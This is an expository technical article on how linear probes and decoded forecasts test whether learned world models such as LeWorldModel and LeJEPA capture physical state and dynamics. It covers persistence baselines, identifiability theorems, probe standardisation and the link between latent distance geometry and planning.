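# Probing a model's representations and decoding its forecasts as tests of learned world dynamics

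## What is being tested, and the two kinds of test

A world model represents the state of an environment and predicts how that state changes. The state is the set of quantities that determine what a system does next, such as positions and velocities. The dynamics is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and any action. A programmer writes the dynamics into a simulator, but a learned world model has to infer the rule from examples. These are usually video, game frames or recorded simulations, and they are seldom labeled with positions and velocities.

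A network can predict its training data well without learning the dynamics, because many patterns in a dataset only correlate with the physics. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current video generators capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour (objects mostly fall, liquids flow) but do not enforce physical laws. It leaves open whether training on passively observed video can produce a model of the dynamics at all. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of a generated clip in which an apple falls. The apple may fall because the model learned the dynamics, or only because the text prompt mentioned a falling apple.

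The answer matters to people who build these models because they routinely choose among checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive points in training) by how well each predicts one step ahead, as Cheung and He (2026) point out in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. They assume that better prediction means a better model, and if that assumption is wrong, they may keep the wrong copy. The answer also matters to people who interpret networks. Before they can say that a model represents velocity, for example, they need to know whether their finding reflects the model or the tool they used to measure it.

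### The parts of a model

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small system whose parts are easy to tell apart. Its encoder turns an observation, here one video frame, into a vector of 192 numbers. That vector is the latent, or embedding, of the frame. Its predictor takes the present latent and an action to the next latent:

z_t = enc(o_t)

ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t)

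Here o_t is the frame at time t, a_t is the action, and the hat marks a predicted value. In some environments the predictor also receives the latents of the two previous frames.

LeWorldModel is a JEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture. Training pushes the predicted latent towards the latent that the encoder produces for the real next frame, and never compares pixels. An encoder could trivially satisfy this objective by mapping every frame to the same vector, which would make prediction perfect but the latents useless. This is called collapse, and Maes and colleagues prevent it with a second training term that spreads the latents out. Even without collapse, each model ends up with its own latent scale, so an error of 0.8 in latent units doesn't correspond to a known distance in metres and isn't comparable with the same figure from another model.

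Other models predict the pixels themselves, generating game frames in response to actions or clips from text. Anyone can look at their output, but judging that a picture looks plausible does not measure its accuracy. Many of these models have no component that explicitly holds the state, so a tester picks an internal layer and treats its activity as the latent. For either kind of model, the tester then needs a decoder that maps the latent to something checkable, whether physical quantities or an image.

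### Fitting a probe to frozen latents

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying image classifiers. Alain and Bengio compared the probe to a thermometer because it takes a reading at one point in the network without changing the network.

To probe a world model, researchers freeze it (hold its weights fixed) and run frames through its encoder, choosing frames whose true state a simulator recorded. They fit a readout from the latents to a known quantity, such as position, on part of the recordings and score it on the rest. A linear probe is a readout that can only compute a weighted sum of the latent values. A light probe is a small nonlinear readout, such as a two-layer network or a single attention layer. *H-JEPA* (2026) uses a two-layer network. *PhyLatent* (2026) uses a linear fit and splits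 its data by whole episodes, so that neighbouring frames of one run are never on both sides of the split.

The usual score is R², the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values)

A perfect prediction scores 1. Always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Some papers, including *H-JEPA*, instead report the fraction on the right, 1 − R².

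A probe measures how easily a simple readout can recover a quantity from the model's representation. A high R² does not prove that the representation contains more information about the quantity than the pixels of the frame did. Alain and Bengio invoke the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which no layer can add information about a target that its input lacked. The readout has to stay simple because a strong enough network would find the ball in the raw image.

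The score also depends on the probe, including how much data it is fitted on. In *PhyLatent*, a linear probe on LeWorldModel's latents for a robot-arm task reached an R² of 0.744 with all its fitting data and 0.268 on the same latents with one per cent of it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review about language models, reports that probes recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. Researchers have devised control tasks to separate what the probe learned from what the model learned.

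### Predicting ahead and decoding the prediction

Unlike a probe of this kind, the other test involves the predictor. Cheung and He fit a decoder on the latents of real frames only and then freeze it. They encode the present frame, give the predictor that latent and the true action, and decode the predicted latent into a position in physical units. They compare this decoded forecast with where the object went. They also decode the latent of the real next frame. Any error in that position arises without the predictor, so the error the predictor adds is the difference between the two errors.

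A decoder trained on predicted latents may learn to correct the predictor's habitual mistakes, which would make the learned dynamics look more accurate than they are. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of planning with LeWorldModel, trains its picture decoder on true latents and then on predicted ones as well. This does little harm there, because the paper uses the decoder to check that predicted latents have not lost all visual information, not to measure the dynamics.

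Many vision models have no predictor to test. In *Frozen Forecasting*, Walker, Vélez and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network on each model's frozen latents to forecast the latents of the next twelve frames from those of four observed frames. Readouts fitted only on observed frames then turned the forecast latents into pixels, depth, point tracks and object boxes. A good score means that the latents hold enough information for a newly trained forecaster to use, which can be true even if the original model learned no dynamics.

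A forecast can cover one step or many. In a rollout, the model uses each prediction as its next input, so errors can build up. In an open-loop rollout, the model gets no new observations, only the actions.

Forecasts need something to beat. The persistence baseline is the forecast that nothing changes: the next state equals the present one. The constant-velocity baseline repeats the last displacement:

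ŝ_{t+1} = s_t + (s_t − s_{t−1})

A skill score compares the model with such a baseline. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the baseline's, so a model as accurate as the baseline scores 0 and a less accurate one has a negative score.

### A ball that moves one metre

Suppose each clip shows a ball on a line. The ball is equally likely to start anywhere from 0 to 10 m, and it moves 1 m left or right before the next frame. Both directions are equally likely wherever it starts.

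If an encoder receives single frames and stores the ball's position exactly, a probe for position scores an R² of 1, but a probe for velocity scores 0 because a still picture gives no information about the ball's direction.

Now add a predictor that copies the present latent. It has learned no dynamics at all. Its forecast misses by exactly 1 m every time, so its mean squared error is 1. The starting positions have a variance of 100/12, about 8.3, and the move adds 1, which gives the next position a variance of about 9.3. The copying forecast therefore scores

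R² = 1 − 1/9.3 ≈ 0.89

That score comes from the persistence baseline, whose skill against persistence is 0, even though it looks like the score of a good model of a moving ball. A predictor that moved every ball in the wrong direction would miss by 2 m and still have an R² of about 0.57. Most of the variance in where a ball ends up comes from where it started, and R² counts that variance as explained even when the predicted motion is wrong.

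Both results are correct. The probe correctly detects position in the model's representations, and the forecast does land close to the ball relative to the width of the track. But neither result shows that the model has learned how balls move. The copying forecast scores much worse if the test is changed in either of two ways. Scoring displacement instead of position lowers its R² to 0. Forecasting further ahead also lowers its R², to about 0.08 after ten steps if each ball keeps its direction, because the copy is then off by 10 m.

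Something similar happens with real models. On the robot-arm task in Cheung and He's experiments, the decoded forecast had a squared error of about 0.245 of the variance, equivalent to an R² of roughly 0.76. But its skill against persistence was −0.64, so it did worse than assuming that nothing moved, and a reader could not have learned this from the R² alone. The predictor added very little of the error, since decoding the real next frame already gave an error of 0.244. The baselines also had an advantage, because Cheung and He computed them from the simulator's true state.

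Probes have also had trouble recovering velocity from trained models. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained models on images of a cart swinging up a pole. With three frames of context, the error in reading velocity from the latents was 10 to 11 per cent of the error of a control probe fitted to shuffled labels. With one frame, it was about 130 per cent, worse than the control. On Maes and colleagues' robot-arm task, a linear probe's output correlated at 0.997 with the block's position but at only 0.095 with the velocity of the arm's joints.

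A probe can also understate what a model has learned. If the ball's predictor receives two successive latents, it can subtract one position from the other to get the velocity and forecast perfectly, even though a probe on any single latent finds no velocity. LeWorldModel's predictor receives three latents on the robot-arm task, so the figure of 0.095 describes one frame's latent and doesn't measure what the whole model can work out.

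### Four claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of world models often slide between four claims:

- A readout can recover the state from the latent.
- The predictor moves the state forward correctly.
- The model uses the state in producing its output.
- What the model learned carries over to new tasks and conditions.

Probes directly test only whether a model has recovered the state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this limit with a cart and pole, using the true state as the "latent" and corrupting the transition rule with more and more noise. Because the latent was the true state, the probes' R² necessarily stayed at 1, while the rollouts and the controller's reward got worse.

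Decoded forecasts can test whether the predictor moves the state correctly, provided that the tester removes the decoder's own error and reports the baselines. Moving the state correctly means, roughly, that predicting in latent space agrees with letting the world take its step and then encoding the result. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider base their formal definition of a faithful world model on this requirement.

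It is harder to show that a model uses the information a probe finds. Belinkov's central criticism of probing is that experimenters train the probe separately from the model, so the probe may find information that plays no part in the model's output. The remedy is to intervene on the model, and he describes work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed grammatical properties from a language model's latents and found that a high probe score did not reliably go with a large drop in performance. A decoded forecast gives partial evidence of use, because a predictor that gets the ball's direction right every time must be using something equivalent to velocity. But it does not show that a planner built on the predictor depends on those forecasts.

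*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested whether task success depended on learned dynamics by replacing the trained predictor with a randomly initialised one and leaving the rest of the planner unchanged. In clean conditions, one system closed a door in 28 of 30 trials with the trained predictor and 27 of 30 with the random one. The planner could succeed by greedily matching latents, and the learned dynamics contributed almost nothing. With a snow perturbation and a later version of the encoder, the system again succeeded in 28 of 30 trials with the trained predictor but in none of 30 with the random one, so success in that case did depend on learned dynamics.

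Both tests need new conditions to show whether what a model has learned carries over. Testers usually score them on held-out recordings of the same kind as the training data, where a correlation that held in training will still hold. An out-of-distribution test uses conditions outside those seen in training, and what it can detect depends on which conditions are changed. The copying forecast still scores 0.89 when the balls start between 20 and 30 m, but its score drops to 0.68 when they move 2 m per step. A predictor that had learned the direction but memorised a step of 1 m would be perfect in the first of these tests and off by 1 m every time in the second.

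*Apple-π* (2026) is a benchmark that tests physical reasoning in video models on scenes with one or several physical laws, using both real and simulated footage. The models generally did worse when a scene chained several laws, so that the position or velocity produced under one became the starting point for the next, than when a single law applied. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws are the same in both. *Apple-π* attributes this second drop mainly to trouble with grounding and tracking under realistic visual conditions. If so, the models fail to recover the state of the scene, and their learned dynamics might be intact.

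## When theory says a linear readout recovers the true state

Researchers normally find out whether a probe can read the state by fitting one. For some training methods, they can also prove that the latent must hold the state in a form that a linear probe can read, provided the data meet certain conditions and training succeeds. These proofs rely on identifiability: hidden variables are identifiable when every solution that training could reach matches them, up to some known class of transformations.

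### Why good prediction leaves the coordinates open

Suppose a JEPA stores a ball's position and predicts the next position perfectly. If its encoder instead stores the cube of the position, a new predictor can take the cube root, apply the old rule and cube the result, and it will predict exactly as well as before. *SJEPA* (2026) proves this for every reversible recoding of the latent. But a linear probe's R² for position drops from 1 to 0.6 if positions follow a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1).

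Perfect prediction alone identifies the state only up to an arbitrary invertible function, which guarantees nothing about linear probes. A linear probe requires recovery up to an invertible linear map, because it can learn to undo any such map but not a nonlinear function such as cubing. Recovery up to a rotation is stronger, since it also preserves distances. The strongest guarantee is that each latent coordinate equals one state variable, up to order and sign.

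### The LeJEPA theorem

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved a guarantee of recovery up to a rotation for LeJEPA, a training method LeCun and Balestriero introduced in 2025. LeWorldModel, the small system described earlier, adds a predictor and actions to this method.

LeJEPA's objective has two parts. The alignment loss pulls together the latents of two related observations, such as two frames of a video. The other, SIGReg, projects the latents onto many random directions and penalises any departure from a standard Gaussian. This prevents collapse, because a constant latent is not Gaussian. LeJEPA itself has no predictor.

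Write s for the true state at one moment, s′ for the state a little later, and h(s) for the latent that the encoder produces from an image of s. If SIGReg succeeds completely, training solves this problem:

minimise E‖h(s′) − h(s)‖², subject to h(s) having a standard Gaussian distribution

Klindt and colleagues make three assumptions about the world. The state variables are independent, and each evolves without influence from the others. The dynamics is stationary, meaning that the states have the same distribution at both moments. Noise is additive: the next value of a variable is some function of its present value plus a random term that doesn't depend on it. For the main theorem they also assume that the state is Gaussian and that all its N variables follow the same linear rule:

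s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's values at the two moments. Each variable drifts back towards its average while noise perturbs it, roughly like a particle on a spring. The latent must also have exactly N numbers.

Under these conditions the alignment loss can't go below 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches that value only if h(s) = Qs, where Q is a rotation or reflection. A linear probe would then score an R² of 1 on every state variable. The researchers checked the proofs in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, but assumed several standard results.

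### Why a nonlinear distortion raises the loss

Since the latents have a fixed variance, bringing two of them closer together is the same as making them more highly correlated. Consider an encoder that stores s² − 1 instead of s. Given the present s, the average value of s′² is ρ²s² + (1 − ρ²), so the average value of s′² − 1 is

ρ²(s² − 1)

The squared feature therefore has a correlation of only ρ² between the two moments, compared with ρ for s itself. If ρ = 0.95, then ρ² = 0.9025. Cubic features have an even lower correlation, ρ³.

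Any function of a Gaussian variable (with finite variance) splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and these parts are uncorrelated with each other. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the shares of variance in each part, the correlation between the two moments is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1, so this sum equals ρ only if the whole function is linear. For example, if ρ is 0.95, an encoder with a tenth of its variance in the quadratic part gets 0.945. Every number in the best latent is therefore a linear function of the state. SIGReg also makes these numbers uncorrelated with equal variance, so the linear map can only be a rotation or reflection.

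SIGReg alone does not guarantee that a linear readout recovers the true state. One test case in the paper rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, which twists the plane into a spiral. The result is still exactly Gaussian, so only the alignment loss excludes it.

Real training stops a little short of the optimum, but Klindt and colleagues prove that the guarantee degrades gradually. If the alignment loss exceeds its linear optimum by δ, the nonlinear part of the latent has a variance of at most δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)). The denominator is 0.095 when ρ is 0.95 and about 0.002 when ρ is 0.999, so the bound is very loose for pairs of nearly identical frames.

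### How much depends on the assumptions

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds that meet their three assumptions, only a Gaussian distribution guarantees linear recovery. For other distributions, the slowest-changing function of a variable still increases with the variable, but not linearly. An optimal latent would then preserve the order of the values but distort their spacing.

This result concerns exact guarantees. When the researchers varied the shape of the distribution in simulations, recovery peaked at the Gaussian, as predicted, but with SIGReg it stayed high over a broad range of shapes. A Gaussian state isn't enough for the guarantee, because the proof also uses the linear transition rule. For example, the proof doesn't cover a transition in the paper's appendix that keeps the state Gaussian but flips the sign of small values.

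The requirement that all variables change at similar speeds may matter more in practice. Suppose one variable has a correlation of 0.99 between frames and another has 0.95. The square of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.98, higher than that of the fast variable, so an encoder with room for two numbers does better by storing the slow variable and its square than by storing both variables. Klindt and colleagues observed this in training. Their analysis requires the fastest variable to change at most twice as fast as the slowest.

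Ordinary mechanics violates the theorem's assumption that each state variable evolves independently, because a moving ball's next position depends on its velocity as well as its present position. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that LeJEPA recovers the position and velocity of a ball in flight.

### One arm, two ways of collecting data

When the data fit the assumptions, recovery is almost perfect. In simulations where an invertible network replaced the camera and the encoder had a matching design, linear probes scored above 0.999 with up to 2,048 state variables. Probes on the raw observations scored between 0.73 and 0.78. With 4,096 variables the score fell to 0.66, but increasing the training batch size from 256 to 1,024 restored it.

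Klindt and colleagues ran a harder test on images of a simulated arm, whose state was the angles of its two joints, a shoulder and a wrist. In one condition, they drew the angles from a Gaussian that spread the poses equally in every direction around a central one, and generated the second pose of each pair with the rule above. Probe R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above.

In the other condition the image pairs came from 10,000 recorded episodes in which a trained controller moved the arm towards goals. The results depended on how many frames separated the two images of a pair:

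| Frames apart | Shoulder from latent (R²) | Wrist from latent (R²) | Latent from both angles (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

With adjacent frames, the probe could not recover the wrist at all. The arm and its rendering were the same in both conditions, so a probe can fail because of how the training data was collected.

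The paper summarizes the second condition by reporting that total R² never exceeds 0.5. That figure comes from the last column, which measures how well the angles predict the latent. A probe instead predicts the angles from the latent, and at eight frames apart it recovered both angles with an R² of about 0.8. Ordinary probing therefore degraded less than the summary suggests.

It is also hard to attribute the damage specifically to non-Gaussian data. The wrist changed about twice as fast as the shoulder at the middle separations, and 13.6 per cent of the recorded shoulder angles lay more than half a turn from zero. An extra full turn of the arm doesn't change the image, so no encoder can tell the two angles apart. Klindt and colleagues also scored every encoder on images with Gaussian poses, which matched the training distribution only for the encoders in the first condition.

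### What a probe score means outside the theorem

The theory fits angles poorly because they wrap around a circle, whereas a Gaussian variable extends along a line. Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, extended the theorem to curved spaces. They proved, for example, that if the states are spread evenly over a sphere and training pushes the latents towards the same distribution, the encoder recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection. The Gaussian is therefore unique only among the flat spaces that Klindt and colleagues considered.

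Another experiment used a two-joint arm, with each angle represented as a point on a circle, so the state had four coordinates. With a two-dimensional Gaussian target, probe R² was 0.493. With a target that matched the arm's geometry, it was 0.996 in five of ten runs and averaged 0.597 in the other five, where optimisation seems to have got stuck. Much of the gap between 0.493 and 0.996 arises because the Gaussian latent has only two dimensions. A linear readout of two numbers can explain at most half the variance of four equally variable coordinates, so 0.493 is close to the maximum. A larger test, with a 130-coordinate state, is better evidence that geometry matters. There, R² was 0.967 with the matching target and 0.795 with a 130-dimensional Gaussian target.

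Klindt and colleagues varied the number of latent dimensions used to encode a state of eight variables. Latents with two, four, six and eight dimensions gave probe scores of 0.24, 0.49, 0.74 and 0.987. The smaller encoders kept as many variables as they had room for and dropped the others, rather than blurring all eight together. A probe for a dropped variable would therefore fail even though the encoder had recovered the ones it kept well.

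Most working models, including LeWorldModel, have the opposite problem, with far more latent dimensions than state variables. In the spiral world, which has two state variables, a linear probe on an encoder with 16 outputs scored 0.998, although a linear function of the state explained only 65 per cent of the latent's variance. The rest came from nonlinear functions of the same two variables. A linear probe can therefore score almost perfectly on a latent that is far from a rotated copy of the state, because it only has to find a combination of the outputs that matches each state variable.

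A low score is ambiguous too, because the encoder may have dropped the variable or kept it in a distorted form, like the cubed position in the example. A light probe can help tell these cases apart, since it can undo a cube but can't restore a missing variable.

The true state behind a photograph is unknown, so Klindt and colleagues probed for nine human-labelled factors, such as pose and background. LeJEPA's average accuracy was 0.677, compared with 0.628 and 0.589 for two other methods trained on the same images, 0.545 for an untrained network and 0.5 for guessing. This result fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because many other differences between the methods could produce a lead of that size.

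### From recovering the state to planning

If the latent is a rotated copy of the state, distances between latents equal distances between states, so a planner that tries to end up close to a goal will choose the same actions in either space. Klindt and colleagues prove this for any cost that stays the same when the state rotates, provided the planner has the true dynamics in latent coordinates. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) calls this condition on the cost strong. A penalty on height alone, for example, does not satisfy it, though the planner could still use one if someone first worked out which direction in the latent corresponds to height.

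In the accompanying experiment, the researchers drew a straight line between the latents of a start image and a goal image of the arm, then replaced each point on the line with the nearest of 10,000 stored images. They divided the length of the resulting path through the joint angles by the direct distance. They call this ratio the control cost, and its ideal value is 1. Over 30 pairs of images, the encoder trained on Gaussian poses was statistically indistinguishable from the ideal, while the one trained on the controller's recordings produced longer paths. Across all the encoders, the control cost fell as linear recovery improved, so a better probe score went with less distorted distances. The experiment didn't test whether an arm would reach its goal, because it used no predictor, actions, forces or conventional planner.

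Rotation causes more trouble when someone wants to change one variable without changing the others. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, give the example of a household robot that must slide a cup without moving a knife. If one latent number mixes the two positions, changing it moves both. Their method searches for the rotation in which each latent number affects as few observed quantities, such as pixels, as possible. They prove that this separates the individual variables, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observations and certain coincidental cancellations do not occur. *SplitJEPA* (2026) also starts from recovery up to a rotation, but separates blocks of variables. Neither method should change the score of an ordinary linear probe, which can already undo a rotation.

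### What remains unproven about the predictor

The theorem implies that, at the optimum, the latents follow the same transition rule as the state. But in the assumed world, that rule involves no actions and has only one unknown, ρ. LeJEPA also has no predictor that could learn the rule.

Klindt and colleagues therefore tried adding a predictor. With eight state variables, probe R² was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear predictor and 0.988 with a small neural network. The linear predictor also converged to the correct rule, multiplication by ρ. They have not proved that training must give these results, even with a linear predictor. A neural network also raises the problem described in *SJEPA*, that a flexible predictor could compensate for a distorted latent without increasing the loss. Training did not produce such a solution here, but these were simulations that met the theorem's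 other assumptions.

*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) gives a theorem that includes the predictor. It assumes that prediction errors are Gaussian, both in the model and in the world, and places no constraint on the overall distribution of the latents. If the predictions also cover the whole latent space, the best solution recovers the state up to a linear map and a shift.

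For models with actions, such as LeWorldModel, Klindt and colleagues claim only that a good encoder makes the dynamics no harder to learn. For example, if the true rule is linear in the state, it is also linear in a rotated latent. They expect that a proof for the predictor itself would require training actions that push the system in every direction of its state space. Actions from a controller that always steers toward its goal may not meet this condition.

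## How probes rescale features, and what that hides

A linear probe can undo any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions of the latent and shrinks others. Its score therefore doesn't show how large a quantity was in the latent before the probe rescaled it. That size matters when a model trains on latent error or a planner compares latents by distance.

### Position at one-hundredth scale

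Suppose a latent consists of two numbers, the brightness b of the scene and the position x of a ball multiplied by 0.01:

z = (b, 0.01x)

Brightness and position, x, are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second number in the representation is x/100, so a probe with a weight of 100 on that number and 0 on the first returns x exactly, for an R² of 1.

Yet the ball's position hardly affects latent distances. Between two randomly chosen frames, brightness contributes 2 to the squared distance on average, while position contributes 0.0002, or 0.01 per cent of the total. Moving the ball from x = −2 to x = 2, nearly its whole range, shifts the latent by 0.04, which is less than the shift from a brightness change of 0.05.

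Suppose a predictor forecasts brightness perfectly but always outputs 0 for the second number. Its mean squared latent error is 0.0001, and the latent's total variance is 1.0001, so its latent forecast has an R² of 0.9999. The decoded position is 100 × 0 = 0 wherever the ball goes, so the position forecast has an R² of 0. Training on latent error does little to correct this, because predicting the ball's motion perfectly would lower the loss by only 0.0001. A probe on the encoder's latents can't detect the fault because it is in the predictor, but a decoder fitted on real latents and applied to the predicted ones would reveal it.

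*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear decoder can recover the state exactly from a Gaussian latent even when the correlation between squared latent distances and squared state distances is smaller than any given positive number. The paper defines the metric leverage of a latent direction as its expected contribution to the squared distance between two random latents, which equals twice the variance along that direction.

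The proof builds such a latent from n coordinates of variance 1 that have nothing to do with the state, plus m state variables multiplied by α. The correlation is then

1 / √(1 + n / (mα⁴))

With one coordinate of each kind and α = 0.01, as in the brightness example, it is 0.0001. At α = 0.5 it is still only 0.24.

The formula also shows that other features can obscure a state variable even when it isn't small. LeWorldModel's training pushes all directions of the latent towards equal variance, which works against differences in scale as large as the one in the brightness example. But suppose that 2 of its 192 latent dimensions held a position at full scale and the other 190 held unrelated things. Setting α = 1 then gives a correlation of 0.10. A linear probe would put zero weight on the 190 unrelated dimensions, whereas a distance includes them all.

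### What standardisation changes

Testers often fit probes by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. For a single feature f and target x, it chooses the weight w that minimises

Σ(x − wf)² + λw²

The solution is w = Σfx / (Σf² + λ). In the example, f = 0.01x. With 10,000 frames, Σfx is 100 and Σf² is 1, so a penalty of λ = 1 halves the weight from 100 to 50. The probe then outputs 0.5x, and its R² is 0.75.

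Standardisation subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The feature becomes x, Σf² becomes 10,000, and the same penalty shrinks the weight by only one part in 10,001. R² rises to nearly 1, although the model and its latents are the same. Without standardisation, R² also depends on the number of frames, and would be 0.17 with 1,000 frames and 0.99 with 100,000. The correlation between the probe's output and the true position would be 1 in every case, because the penalty shrinks all the predictions by the same factor.

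A fixed penalty can distort comparisons between real models. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, read the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes from DINOv3, an image model from Meta. With a ridge penalty of 1, the trained model scored an R² of 0.88 and an untrained copy with random weights scored 0.33. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the scores rose to 0.91 and 0.66, which cut the apparent advantage of training by more than half. The fixed penalty had a much larger effect on the untrained network because its features had 14 to 29 times less total variance.

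Without a penalty, standardisation makes no difference to an exact least-squares fit, because the weights can adjust to offset any change of scale. It matters when the probe is fitted by gradient descent and training stops early. In the example, plain gradient descent corrects the weight on position 10,000 times more slowly than the weight on brightness, because its speed is proportional to the feature's variance. Slow fitting may be why a more flexible probe can score lower than a linear one. On a block-pushing task, Hu and colleagues obtained a mean R² of 0.92 with an exact ridge fit to LeWorldModel's latents, but 0.88 with a two-layer network trained for 30 epochs. They attribute such differences to unfinished optimisation.

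Standardising each coordinate doesn't enlarge every weak direction. If the example's latent is rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates are mostly brightness, and position appears only as a small difference between them. Their standard deviations are equal, so standardisation leaves position as weak relative to brightness as before. Whitening finds the latent's principal directions and scales each to the same variance, so it would make position vary as much as brightness.

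### From batch normalisation to attentive probes

Batch normalisation makes standardisation part of the probe. During fitting, a layer in front of the classifier rescales each feature using its mean and standard deviation in the current batch of examples. At test time the layer uses stored averages, so it and the linear classifier together are still one linear map. The layer makes large weights easier to reach without adding a new kind of readout.

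In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of normalisation on 26 image models. Normalisation raised accuracy strongly for SimSiam and MaskFeat, whose features have uneven scales, and made no difference for DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3. A ranking of models by unnormalised probes therefore partly reflects how each model scales its features.

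Marks and colleagues found the same pattern with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the closest labelled images in latent space. This classifier fits no weights, so it cannot compensate for differences in scale between features. In the brightness example, a frame's nearest neighbours would share its brightness, but the ball could be almost anywhere in them. After standardisation, the ball would also be in a similar position. Once the researchers had normalised the features, nearest-neighbour and linear probes ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

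An attentive probe adapts the features far more. A video encoder typically produces one vector for each small patch of a clip, and a simple readout averages them. An attentive probe instead learns a weighted average whose weights depend on the clip's content, so it can concentrate on the few patches that matter. In *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) used an attentive probe on the video model V-JEPA and passed the weighted average through a two-layer network and a linear classifier. They reasoned that V-JEPA's training objective gave no grounds to expect linearly separable features.

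Replacing average pooling with an attentive probe on the same frozen encoder raised accuracy from 56.7 to 73.7 per cent on Kinetics-400, a dataset of human actions, and from 50.1 to 66.2 per cent on Something-Something-v2, where the labels depend more on motion. Some of this gain may come from giving more weight to the relevant patches, and some from the probe's nonlinear layers, but the comparison doesn't separate the two. Both results are for action labels rather than physical quantities.

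The attentive probe must learn its adaptation from labelled examples. When Bardes and colleagues reduced the number of examples from about 287 to 29 per class on Kinetics-400, the accuracy of their highest-resolution model fell from 80.6 to 68.2 per cent, while VideoMAEv2's fell from 67.8 to 37.0 per cent. Both encoders were frozen throughout, but the difference between the two models grew from 13 to 31 points.

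### Readable states with misordered distances

Hu and colleagues checked whether trained world models show the gap that their proposition allows. They measured the rank correlation between latent distance and state distance over pairs of held-out frames for LeWorldModel and two variants. Both variants used the simulator's true state during training. Aux added a network that learned to decode the state from the latent, and SCALE added a loss that pushed latent distances to correlate with state distances.

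| Task | LeWorldModel: probe R² | LeWorldModel: distance correlation | Aux: probe R² | Aux: distance correlation | SCALE: probe R² | SCALE: distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Jointed arm | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Robot arm and cube | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Two rooms | 0.99 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
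| Ball in a maze | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The Aux columns are the most informative, because training the encoder to make the state readable succeeded but hardly changed the distances. The extra network could multiply weak coordinates by large weights, just as a probe does, so the encoder did not have to enlarge them. The cube task is less clear-cut for the original LeWorldModel, because a linear probe could not recover one of the two numbers that describe the gripper's rotation. But the probe's R² for the cube's position was about 0.99, and the distance correlation was still zero.

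The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. DINO-WM is a world model that trains a predictor on the frozen features of DINOv2, another pretrained image model. On the block-pushing task, its mean probe R² was lower than LeWorldModel's (0.87 against 0.92), but its distance correlation was higher (0.70 against 0.13).

Distances matter because the planner tries many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted final latent is closest to the latent of a goal image. With one of the two search methods Hu and colleagues used, SCALE had a higher average success rate than LeWorldModel on all five tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points. Aux's difference from LeWorldModel ranged from −2.2 to +5.2 points, and it did worse than SCALE on every task except block-pushing.

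Better distances are not the whole explanation. On the cube task, Aux gained about 4 points while its distance correlation stayed at 0.03, and its prediction error over several steps was a quarter lower than LeWorldModel's. DINO-WM had well-aligned distances on the block-pushing task but succeeded less often than LeWorldModel, 52 per cent of the time against 64, and its prediction error there was eight times as large. Hu and colleagues prove a bound that contains both sources of failure. It limits how much worse the chosen action sequence can be than the best of M candidates, measured by squared distance to the goal in state space. With perfect predictions, the limit is

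2s√(M(1 − r))

where r is the correlation between latent and state distances to the goal, and s is the standard deviation of the state distances (both distances squared). For 300 candidates and r = 0.9, this allows a shortfall of about 11 standard deviations. The bound shows which errors matter but is far too loose to forecast success.

### How much of the latent the state explains

Instead of comparing distances, Kutluozen and colleagues ask how much of the latent's variance the state accounts for. They write the latent as

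f = Wz̃ + μ + ε

Here z̃ holds the chosen state variables, transformed to be uncorrelated and have unit variance, μ is a constant, and ε is the part of the latent that no linear function of the state can explain. By their definition, the encoder is a linear world model of those variables with residual level σ² if the variance of ε is at most σ² times the variance of Wz̃. When σ² is small, the state accounts for most of the latent's variance. For position in the brightness example, the smallest σ² that meets the definition is 10,000.

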